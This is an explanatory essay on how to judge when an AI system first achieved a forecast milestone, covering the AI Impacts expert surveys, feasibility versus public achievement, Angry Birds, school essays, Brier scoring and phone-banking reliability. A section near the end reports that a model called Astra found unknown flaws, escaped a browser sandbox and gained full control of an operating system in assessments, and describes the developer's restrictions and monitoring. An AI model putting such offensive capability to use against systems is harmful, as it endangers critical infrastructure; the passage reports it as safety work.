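# Judging when an AI system first achieved a capability, and grading ambiguous milestones

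## Milestone lists and what it takes to date a capability

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often take the form of lists. Someone writes down tasks that no machine can yet do, such as translating as well as a bilingual person or answering a bank's telephone, and asks informed people when a machine will first do each one. Each entry is a milestone, a described task or level of performance whose first achievement by an AI system people try to forecast. Years later, a grader decides whether each milestone has been achieved and, if so, when. The grader may be one person, a panel or a forecasting website, and each decision is a verdict.

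Dating a capability is harder than milestone lists make it look. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander took 32 tasks that AI researchers had made forecasts about in 2016 and marked each with either a year or a cross. He warned that working out exactly when AI first achieved something is "hard and subjective", and his own essay illustrates the difficulty. Its first table dates the transcription of accented speech to 2022, but a later table marks the same task with a cross. Other careful graders have reached different results on the same list.

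### Why anyone needs the dates

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users post probabilities on thousands of questions. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it, so when it comes due the site can settle it and award or deduct points. People can also use the settled questions to study forecasting. Alexander cites a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. On both the full set and the AI questions, Metaculus beat a simple rule that extrapolates from past frequencies, but its margin in score was smaller on AI (0.88, against 1.25 overall). AI may be harder to predict, or the site may pick harder questions about it.

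People also use these dates to judge whether progress is running ahead of or behind forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all of them had expected AI to move more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Findings like these depend on when the scorer thinks each milestone was reached. If a lenient grader credits a system with a task a year before a strict one would, every forecast for that task shifts a year toward being too late.

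Some forecasts avoid much of this trouble because they concern a published number, which a task described in one sentence about folding clothes does not have. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In spring 2026, forecasters predicted the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of that year for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. METR added a new model on 8 May, while the survey was still open, and anyone could look up how far the figure had moved.

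### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Alexander's 32 tasks come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first round. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues in machine learning, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016. The broadest question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate part of the questionnaire covered the 32 narrow tasks, which included transcribing speech in a noisy room, assembling any Lego set, beating the best StarCraft players and proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal.

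Respondents forecast when the tasks would become "feasible", not when AI would actually do them. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces the definition they read, under which a task is feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The definition sensibly keeps a forecast about technology from becoming a forecast about budgets and fashion. But it also requires graders to judge a hypothetical, and they disagree about whether to accept it.

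Each researcher saw four tasks, picked at random, in one of two question forms. In the "fixed probabilities" form the respondent gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the "fixed years" form the respondent gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (Grace and colleagues' paper has 25 for the middle figure; the questionnaire has 20.)

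People answer the two forms differently, even though they are logically equivalent, since each asks for three points on the same curve of probability against time. Alexander notes that for sorting images into classes, researchers put even odds at 2020 when asked to name a year, but also gave a 50% chance when asked about 2026. The gap is wider for occupations. In AI Impacts' figures, the median respondent asked for a date put even odds on automating the job of AI researcher 50 years away, while the median respondent asked about a point 50 years away gave a 10% chance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

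To get a single forecast for each task, Grace and colleagues pooled the two forms. They fitted a smooth curve from a standard family, the gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points by least squares, and then averaged the curves:

F̄(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that the task is feasible by time t, according to respondent i's fitted curve. The group's forecast is the year in which F̄ reaches 50%. At least 24 people considered each task, but n is small compared with the full sample of 352.

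The way researchers' answers are summarized can change how accurate their forecast looks, even when the date of achievement is fixed. Grace and colleagues report a pooled forecast that AI would write high-school essays by 2026. Alexander used the median answers instead and got 2023. He also dated the achievement to 2023, so he called the experts exactly right. Measured against the same date, the pooled forecast was three years too late.

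A single year also doesn't show how unsure the respondents were. For the automation of all tasks or occupations, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the median with a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A milestone that arrives several years before or after its 50% date may still fall well within the range the forecasters thought possible.

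### Scoring an answer

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score. Take the difference between each probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, square it, and average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

A researcher in 2016 might have given an 80% chance that folding laundry would be feasible for AI within ten years and a 30% chance for assembling Lego. If a grader in 2026 rules that AI has managed the laundry but not the Lego, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and their mean is 0.065, a good score. If a stricter grader looks at the same robots and rules that AI has managed neither, the laundry term becomes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the mean rises to 0.365, which is worse than the 0.25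 the researcher would have scored by giving both tasks a 50% chance.

Answers in the fixed-probabilities form are more awkward to grade with a Brier score. A respondent's 50% year is a 50% forecast that the milestone will be achieved by then, which scores 0.25 whether or not it is, so only the 10% and 90% years can make the respondent's score better or worse. Alexander instead compared each 50% year with his own date of achievement and counted how many milestones came early and how many late. To do this, a grader needs to know the year each milestone was achieved, not just whether it was achieved by a deadline, which is all a Brier score requires.

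The ten-year forecasts from 2016 reached their deadlines in May and June 2026. Respondents had expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, and Grace and colleagues ended their paper by hoping that these near-term forecasts would show how reliable individual experts are.

### The later rounds

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. The numbers of respondents in the table come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the HLMI forecasts come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

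| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | Year of even odds for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The 2022 round kept the old questions and wording, even for tasks that AI had arguably done already. In 2019, for example, the program Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, and the judges Alexander cites agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win that tournament. The researchers surveyed in 2022 still gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it by 2027. Alexander reads this as a failure to predict the past. Some respondents may instead have known about Pluribus but had a stricter standard for winning the World Series. Nobody asked them whether AI had already met the milestone. Still,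 ignorance of past results can't explain all their errors. Alexander points out that they did just as badly on five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT accomplished three months after the survey closed.

AI Impacts lengthened the task list for its 2023 survey. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a profile of the survey's lead researcher, gives the total as 39, including building a payments-processing website. Little else changed, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the questionnaire nearly identical to its predecessors.

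The most recent round appeared in September 2026, more than 18 months after the fieldwork. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. Portfolio's article covers the forecasts for HLMI and for occupations, and the researchers' views on risk. It gives no verdicts on individual milestones, but this is only weak evidence that the paper has none, because a news article leaves out most of a long survey.

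### What a verdict has to settle

One of the plainest items on the 2016 list is "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee." To date this milestone, a grader has to decide which system to credit, what the task and its conditions are, which standard of human performance to apply, what evidence to accept, and which day to record.

Milestones on the same list differ in how they restrict the system. The Lego item requires non-specialised robotics hardware, and the five-kilometre race item requires a two-legged robot. The laundry item has no such requirement, so as written, a machine that only folds shirts might qualify, though a robot that a person controls remotely presumably would not.

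The conditions are just as open. Laundry could mean a stack of identical T-shirts laid flat, or a heap from the dryer that includes a fitted sheet. The grader must also decide whether the robot has to fold garments it has never handled, and how many it must fold in a row to count as reliable.

The human bar is the level of human performance that a system must match, whether that of a novice, a typical person, a professional or the best in the world. Here the system must match the median shop employee on both quality and speed. The item gives no figure for either, so someone would have to measure shop staff's performance. Small changes in wording can move the bar substantially. Alexander's table shortens the item to folding laundry "as well as the best humans", which drops the speed requirement and raises the standard from the median shop employee to the best humans.

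A company's video of one neatly folded pile is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many attempts failed. A paper with success rates over several hundred garments is much better, and a timed contest against shop staff, with a neutral judge of the folds, would be better still. Someone who applies the 2016 definition strictly could accept weaker evidence than any of these, namely a good argument that a leading lab would manage the task within the year.

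The grader must still choose a date. Suppose a lab's robot first matches the shop worker in March, the lab publishes in June, and outsiders repeat the result in November. A grader could defend any of these dates. Under the definition of "feasible", the date may be even earlier, as far back as the previous spring, because the task became feasible once a lab needed less than a year to finish it. A forecast that ran to the end of that previous year could come true under this definition but fail under the other three dates.

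Graders hold several views on when a milestone has been met. Some keep to the 2016 definition and count what a well-funded lab could build within a year, whether or not any lab has built it. Others count only what somebody has done and disclosed, and a 2019 survey reworded the question along those lines. For services such as phone banking, a more demanding view holds that a system must work for ordinary customers under everyday conditions before anyone dates the achievement. Others prefer not to name a date and instead measure progress on a continuous scale, as METR does with its time horizon. Even graders who share a view may disagree about what "as well as a human" requires, whether the literal wording or the intended meaning governs, who decides that, and which event fixes the date.

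## Counting what a laboratory could do, or only what it has shown

Two graders can agree on everything AI labs have published and still reach different verdicts if one grades what a lab could do and the other counts only what a lab has done and disclosed. For many milestones this makes no difference. For example, once Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, both graders could mark the poker milestone as achieved. They disagree about tasks that no leading lab has seriously attempted, including several on the 2016 list.

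### The case for grading feasibility

The 2016 respondents forecast feasibility, so a grader checking their accuracy should grade feasibility. A researcher who gave even odds that machines could master the video game Angry Birds by 2020 made a claim about the state of machine learning in 2020. That claim might still have been true even if no lab worked on Angry Birds.

Labs also stop short of milestones for reasons that have little to do with their ability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, among the near misses. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server but did not beat the very best. If a lab gets that far, publishes and moves its staff to other work, a grader who waits for a public win may keep marking the milestone as not achieved for many years, however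 much the methods improve.

Someone who uses public achievement as a stand-in for feasibility will date some milestones too late and none too early, because anything a lab has done is feasible, but plenty of things may be feasible that no lab has done. This bias is a serious problem if the purpose is to learn whether experts expect progress too soon or too late.

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023, counting only public achievements. He concluded that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. By then the leading labs were putting much of their effort into language models, so he may have found slow progress in games partly because labs had stopped working on them.

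### The case for waiting until somebody does it

Nobody can observe what a lab would have built, so anyone grading feasibility has to estimate how far existing methods are from the task and how much a year of well-funded work would add. The survey respondents made the same sort of judgement in 2016, which means the grader is scoring one expert guess against another. A grader who sympathises with the experts can also excuse almost any missed forecast by saying that nobody tried.

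In late 2019, Zhang and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and used 296 responses in their forecasting analysis. They took 18 milestones from the 2016 list and added four. They changed the question from when each milestone would be feasible to when it would be "achieved and made public", so that people could tell more objectively whether a forecast had come true.

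The new wording limits what anyone can learn by comparing the two surveys. Let F be the date when a task becomes feasible and A the date when somebody achieves it and makes it public. F cannot come after A, so for any consistent group of forecasters:

even-odds date for F ≤ even-odds date for A

Suppose the 2019 date for A is earlier than the 2016 date for F. Nobody asked the 2019 researchers for a date for F, but theirs must be no later than their date for A, so they expect the task sooner than the 2016 researchers did. If the 2019 date for A is later, we can infer much less. Researchers may have become more pessimistic, or they may expect labs to take a few years to get round to the task.

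For 13 of the 18 shared milestones, the 2019 date was earlier. It was 24.7 years earlier for writing a *New York Times* bestseller and 29.3 years earlier for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers' beliefs have certainly changed in such cases. That follows from the definitions, but the data are less conclusive. Different people answered the two surveys, and the 2019 survey averaged only 36.5 forecasts per milestone. Tested individually, only three milestones showed a statistically significant difference, and only on one of the two test statistics. Some of the descriptions had also changed. The 2016 list had a high-school history essay, while the 2019 list had a ten-page essay for a college class.

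The new wording doesn't make graders agree either. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published its program Agent57. Levermore, writing three years later and also requiring public achievement, marked it as not achieved. The milestone requires a win over professional game testers on all Atari games, while Agent57 beat a human benchmark on a standard set of 57. Overall, Levermore counted ten milestones as achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. He had set aside the question of what labs could do if they tried, so this uncertainty came from other sources.

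He tried to grade the 2016 question with public evidence. If a task is feasible on a given day, a lab that starts at once should finish it within a year. He therefore took the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and checked whether any lab had publicly met each milestone by 6.5 years. The extra year gives a lab time to do the work, but the method still misses feasible tasks that no lab tried, so he accepted that his count was probably too low.

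### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs in and around flimsy structures, and must destroy every pig with the birds provided. The 2016 milestone was to play new levels better than the best human players. In Levermore's table, the median answers were a 10% chance of this being feasible within two years, a 50% chance within four and a 90% chance within six, or by 2022. In both surveys, it had the earliest 50% date of the milestones that Zhang and colleagues compared.

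Unusually for the list, an annual contest tests this ability. Renz and fellow researchers began holding it at AI conferences in 2012. Its declared goal, according to Renz's *AIBIRDS*, is an agent that plays as well as the best humans or better. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Renz et al., 2016) explains that the agents cannot see the game's internal physics and have to work from screenshots of the live game. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) adds that they play levels new to them under a time limit.

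At the Angry Birds AI competition, humans play against the agents after the agents have played each other. Sebastian Rudolph had the best human score in 2017, and TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference* credits him with saving "the honour of mankind". According to *Hi-Phy* (2021), a paper on testing physical reasoning, no program had outperformed humans in any of these matches since 2013. *Angry AI Birds*, a December 2022 blog post, repeats the contest's account that no agent based on deep learning had even reached the semi-final, and that the best agents of any kind played far worse than good human players.

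This case is easy for a grader who requires public achievement. The milestone had not been achieved as of early 2023, and forecasters who had given it a 90% chance of happening by 2022 were wrong. A grader who counts what a laboratory could have done must first explain why the machines kept losing.

One explanation is that nobody with enough resources tried. Zhang and colleagues note that academic labs, which typically have less computing power, had won the contest in most years. The game's simple inputs and immediate feedback on each shot seem well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. If this explanation is right, the task may have been feasible by 2020 but neglected.

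The contest's organisers have suggested instead that deep learning doesn't suit the game, because the agents see only video. The best evidence on this comes from *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (2021), by Xue, Pinto, Renz and colleagues. They designed 75 templates for Angry Birds levels and generated 100 levels from each. The templates fall into 15 groups, and all the levels in a group can be solved with the same physical idea, such as rolling a round object into a pig or knocking away the block that holds up a tower.

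The team compared four reinforcement-learning agents with agents from the contest that followed hand-written strategies. On new levels from templates they had trained on, the learning agents passed about 33% of levels when given a symbolic description of the objects on screen and about 24% when given screenshots. Three of the hand-written agents, all past champions of the contest, passed about 15%. The order reversed on levels from unfamiliar templates that called for the same physical idea, where the learning agents passed between 9% and 14% and the champions passed almost twice as many.

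Xue and colleagues also put the agents on a scale modelled on human IQ:

Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 × Z / |Z_random|

Z is the average gap between an agent's pass rate and the human pass rate, measured in human standard deviations. Z_random is the same figure for an agent that shoots at random. The score is scaled so that average human play gets 100 and random play gets 0. The best agent, Bambirds, scored 14. The humans were volunteers with little experience of the game, but they were shown the bird's path so that poor aim wouldn't count against them.

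The reversal supports the view that learning agents of this kind pick up habits that fit particular levels and don't carry over. It gives less support to the complaint about video. The agents that received symbolic descriptions didn't have to interpret a picture, yet they passed only 12% and 14% of levels on unfamiliar templates, against 10% and 9% for those that used screenshots. All four were small systems that a university group had trained. Their failure is good evidence about the methods people were entering in the contest, but much weaker evidence about what a leading lab could have done with a year and far more computing power, which was the 2016 question.

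Even the forecasts for this milestone are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues calculated that researchers gave it a 50% chance of happening by mid-2020 in the 2016 survey, and by late 2022 in the 2019 survey. Three more years of human victories may have discouraged researchers, or they may have thought the task just as easy as before but doubted that any lab would take it on.

A more recent comparison comes from *DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text. The best model on Angry Birds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of levels, against 65% for a non-expert human. These percentages are consistent with 14 and 22 levels out of 34, so the sample is small. The models sometimes hit an exposed pig directly, but they were poor at bringing down a whole structure by removing the right block. Several models matched or slightly exceeded the human's average number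 of stars on the levels they completed.

Several generations of stronger models have followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it isn't clear that anyone has entered one in the contest. Without a win over the best human players, a grader who requires public achievement would still mark the milestone as not achieved in October 2026. A grader who requires only feasibility has a better case for marking it achieved now than in 2022. A general-purpose model from early 2025 could already complete nearly two-thirds as many levels as a casual player, and a lab that set out to win could train a newer model on the game. I would not call that proof, because the experts of 2016 also expected AI to win soon.

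### Go on a human's ration of games

Another neglected milestone on the 2016 list was to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. By the questionnaire's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaGo had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, had played about 50,000 in his life. To meet the milestone, a program would have to learn from roughly 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo played.

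The median estimates gave this a 10% chance of being feasible after 3.5 years, a 50% chance after 8.5 and a 90% chance after 19.5. Levermore marked it as not achieved in February 2023, almost two years before the 50% date. That date passed in late 2024, so a grader now has to decide whether it was too early.

For Angry Birds, a grader can examine years of failed attempts at an annual contest. The Go milestone has no such contest, and labs have little commercial reason to attempt it, because AlphaGo has already beaten Lee Sedol and a lab that wants a strong Go program can let it play more games. Someone might pursue the restricted version to study how efficiently machines learn, but if nobody does, the lack of a result is almost no evidence about whether the milestone is possible. Zhang and colleagues left the Go milestone out of their 2019 list.

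A reader of Levermore's post objected that his rule was stricter than the question the experts had answered, and gave Angry Birds as an example of a task that looked achievable but had gone out of fashion. In reply, Levermore considered what would have happened if the top labs had started work a year earlier on four tasks: Angry Birds, the restricted Go milestone, folding laundry, and winning at Atari games after only 20 minutes of training. He thought there was a 40–50% chance that they would have achieved two of the four by early 2023, though this was a rough estimate that he had considered for less than 15 minutes and didn't put much weight on. He agreed that leaving out such cases was a weakness of both his analysis and the original survey.

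If he meant at least two, and if the four tasks were equally likely and independent, his estimate gives each a chance of somewhat more than one in three. Grading feasibility would then add roughly one or two milestones to the ten he counted. The total would stay well inside his interval of 7 to 15, but the additions would be mostly in games and robotics, where he found AI to be behind schedule.

### The school essay and the argument from silence

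Graders who require public achievement often mark a task "not achieved" because they find no report that AI has done it. The high-school history essay shows how that grade can be wrong.

The 2016 milestone was to write an essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Levermore marked it as not achieved. He had found no case of it, and he reasoned that if a pupil had submitted an essay written entirely by ChatGPT and received high marks, someone would have said so publicly by then.

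Levermore also had some direct evidence. A high-school teacher had graded two of ChatGPT's history essays below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower. A university essay on social policy had earned only 53, a bare pass, and he thought somebody had picked out the best paragraphs for it. But a newspaper had reported that academics used ChatGPT to produce exam answers they said would earn an undergraduate full marks. Levermore discounted this because it was unsourced and because he would have expected more evidence if it were true.

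How much silence should count depends on how likely a success would be to come to light. Let r be the probability that, if a model could do the task, someone would have publicly reported it by now. If nobody makes false reports, then finding no report changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − r)

Suppose nobody has shown a model doing a task, and let r be the probability that someone would have shown it if the model could do it. A grader who starts at even odds and sets r at 0.9 ends up with a 9% probability that the model can do the task. If r is 0.2, the probability is 44%. For the restricted Go milestone, r is close to zero because someone would first have to run an expensive experiment. For a win over the humans at the Angry Birds contest, r is higher only if a capable lab had entered, because the organisers would then announce the result.

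Levermore was in effect setting r quite high for the essay. This had some support, since a huge number of people were using ChatGPT, and journalists and teachers were keen to find out what it could do with homework. But three months is not long, and a pupil who got top marks for a machine's essay had good reason to keep quiet. Researchers hadn't been checking either. Only eight months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had written that language models might already be able to write such an essay, and that to their knowledge nobody had tested recent ones on it.

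Levermore changed his mind after a reader pointed him to a newsletter with examples of essays by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He agreed that these were good enough, though he worried that people tended to overrate machine-written essays and that he might be doing the same. He left his February verdict unchanged because, he said, the chatbot had come out too late for it. His tracker, a spreadsheet with a column for each year, lists the essay as false for January 2023 and true for January 2024.

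He also said it would be reasonable to count the essay in February, since OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before then. I think the 2016 definition requires counting it. If a lab already had a model that could write the essay, the essay was feasible, and Levermore's "false" is defensible only as a judgment of what labs had shown. He had also relaxed his standard of evidence. In February he was looking for a real school essay with a high mark, and later he accepted examples in a newsletter. The milestone's wording allows this, because it specifies an essay that *would* receive high grades. Even a grader who insists on public achievement has to judge what grade an essay would get, though a panel of teachers could settle that in an afternoon by marking essays without knowing who wrote them.

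### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Safety teams at AI companies also have to act before they have proof, and they may resolve the doubt in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

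Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could no longer be confident the model fell short of the definition. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its agentic uses, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards in place.

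On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By 1 September, the company believed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments, the model discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

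OpenAI was right to act on 7 August even though it didn't yet know whether Astra had the capability. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, L the loss if the developer wrongly treats it as absent, and C the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Precautions are worth taking when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + L)

If overlooking the capability would do 50 times as much harm as taking needless precautions, the developer should take precautions once the probability that the system has the capability exceeds about 2%. The August precautions would therefore have been sensible even if further tests had shown that Astra fell short of Critical.

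Someone scoring forecasts has no such reason to lean towards "achieved". Recording a milestone that AI hasn't reached distorts the score about as much as missing one that it has. If a grader credited every capability that had at least a 10% chance of being real, most of the credits near that threshold would be wrong, and forecasters who had expected rapid progress would look much better than they deserved. The grader can also leave a question open until better evidence arrives, whereas OpenAI had to decide in August how to handle a model it was still developing.

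On 7 August a scorer should therefore have recorded the Critical milestone as not yet established, while OpenAI acted as though Astra might already have reached it. A safety team that adopted the scorer's default would have kept the old controls for another 25 days on a model that the company then judged to be Critical.

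## Counting only what works in ordinary service: phone banking

Some graders hold that AI has achieved a capability only when a system delivers it reliably to ordinary users under everyday conditions, because a customer who calls a bank about a lost card gets no help from a system that a lab could build within a year, and little from one that once worked in a demonstration. This standard adds little for a contest such as poker, where Pluribus only had to win. It matters much more for a service such as phone banking, which is on the 2016 list and which banks provide to the public all day.

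### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, applies something close to this standard to his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen, or a year by which it will.

Brooks (2026) distinguishes lab demonstrations from products on the market in several entries of *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. For a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter, he expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. By these estimates, the date could shift by nine years depending on which of the three a grader counts.

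He also uses the label "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but are not what people had promised, usually because humans are helping out of sight. His main example is the robotaxi company Waymo. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

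A bank could run into the same trouble. Suppose its voice system passes one call in twenty to a person. That looks fine on a normal day, but if the bank's app fails one morning, thousands of customers may call about a problem the system has never handled, and they will all need the same few operators. An average over a quiet month would not reveal this weakness.

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he originally meant taxis that needed no human help. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he loosened this standard to count services in which a remote operator can intervene, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. The change makes his prediction easier to refute. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Someone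 who predicted slow progress and grades his own predictions has an interest in strict definitions, so Brooks deserves credit for loosening this one.

The entry closest to phone banking is a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into recognisable patterns. In 2018, Brooks expected a lab demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. He left only a short gap because smart speakers were already in people's homes. In January 2024, he judged that half of what he had described had happened. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud and it did not repeat itself in obvious ways, but it remembered nothing beyond the recent conversation. Two years later, he wrote that he had been too optimistic.

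Brooks's verdict doesn't carry over to phone banking. A human operator has usually never spoken to the caller before, and relies on the account record and colleagues' notes from earlier calls. A voice system could read both, so it can manage without the kind of memory Brooks found missing.

### Reliability over repeated trials

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position through measurement. With Stephan Rabanser, they ask whether someone should trust a new AI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, to make purchases or deal with a customer. In their announcement, *New Paper*, they complain that the industry has no good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. The paper itself, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), borrows from safety-critical engineering and divides reliability into four dimensions, all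 independent of raw capability. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more reliable, so someone has to test its reliability separately.

One such test is to give a system the same task several times. Let p be its chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, then over k tries:

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time (pass^k) = pᵏ

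A voice system that handles a certain kind of call correctly 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight calls, since the chance of eight failures is one in a hundred million. The chance that it succeeds on all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A company can pick the best of the eight calls for a promotional video, but the bank's customers also get the calls that fail. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the system would need to handle about 98.7% of calls correctly.

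These figures assume that every call is equally hard for the system. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on nine kinds of request and always fails on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 90%, but if a tester repeats each request eight times, the system will complete 90% of the requests all eight times, not 43%. A bank can manage this fault much more easily, because it can send the tenth kind of request straight to a person, which it can't do when failures are random.

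Human operators make mistakes too, and the milestone only requires the machine to match them. If operators get 95% of calls right, their chance of eight successes in a row is about 66%, so a grader who insists on near-perfect service is holding the machine to a higher standard than the operators meet. But the five-point gap between 90% and 95% on a single call grows to 23 points over eight calls, so a system that looks almost as good as a person in a short trial can give noticeably worse service to a regular caller.

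Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares models on this basis. Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often failed to consistently solve tasks they were capable of solving, which left a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Even among the latest models, reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely on open-ended tasks.

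### What the phone-banking milestone requires

The 2016 survey asked when AI would provide phone banking "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reprints the full wording, which adds that phone banking includes many one-off tasks, such as helping a customer order a replacement card or explaining how to use part of the bank's website.

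In Levermore's table, the median answers from 2016 gave phone banking a 10% chance of being feasible within three years and a 50% chance within six, or by 2022. By Alexander's figures, the median in the 2022 survey was 2027, so researchers still expected the milestone in about five years. Levermore and Alexander both graded it as not achieved in 2023. In that year's survey, about 250 researchers considered each task, and phone banking was not among the few they expected to take more than ten years.

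The wording contains three tests, and a grader could settle each of them with records that call centres could reasonably keep.

| Test | Data that would settle it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| As good as human operators | Share of calls resolved; repeat calls about the same problem; errors that auditors find in recordings | The bank, and any contractor that runs its call centre |
| No more annoying than humans | Satisfaction scores; callers who hang up or demand a person; complaints | The bank and its survey firm; outside complaints bodies see some of the complaints |
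| Many one-off tasks | Success and transfers to a human for each kind of request, including rare ones | The bank and the supplier of the voice system |

The share of calls that end without a transfer to a human is not enough for the first test, because it rises both when the system solves a problem and when a caller gives up. Repeat calls help tell the two apart, since a customer whose card never arrived will probably call again within a week or two.

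The comparison also needs a matched group of human operators, preferably with calls assigned at random. Banks have good reason to give the machine the easy calls, which can make a worse system look better. Suppose a voice system resolves 95% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones, while human operators resolve 97% and 80%. If 90% of the system's calls are routine but only half of the operators' are, the system resolves 91.5% of its calls and the operators resolve 88.5% of theirs. The system has the higher overall rate even though the operators are better at both kinds of call.

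Randomly assigning calls to operators or the machine would solve this problem. If operators resolve 92% of calls and the machine resolves 90%, a bank needs roughly 3,200 calls in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large call centre could gather that many in days.

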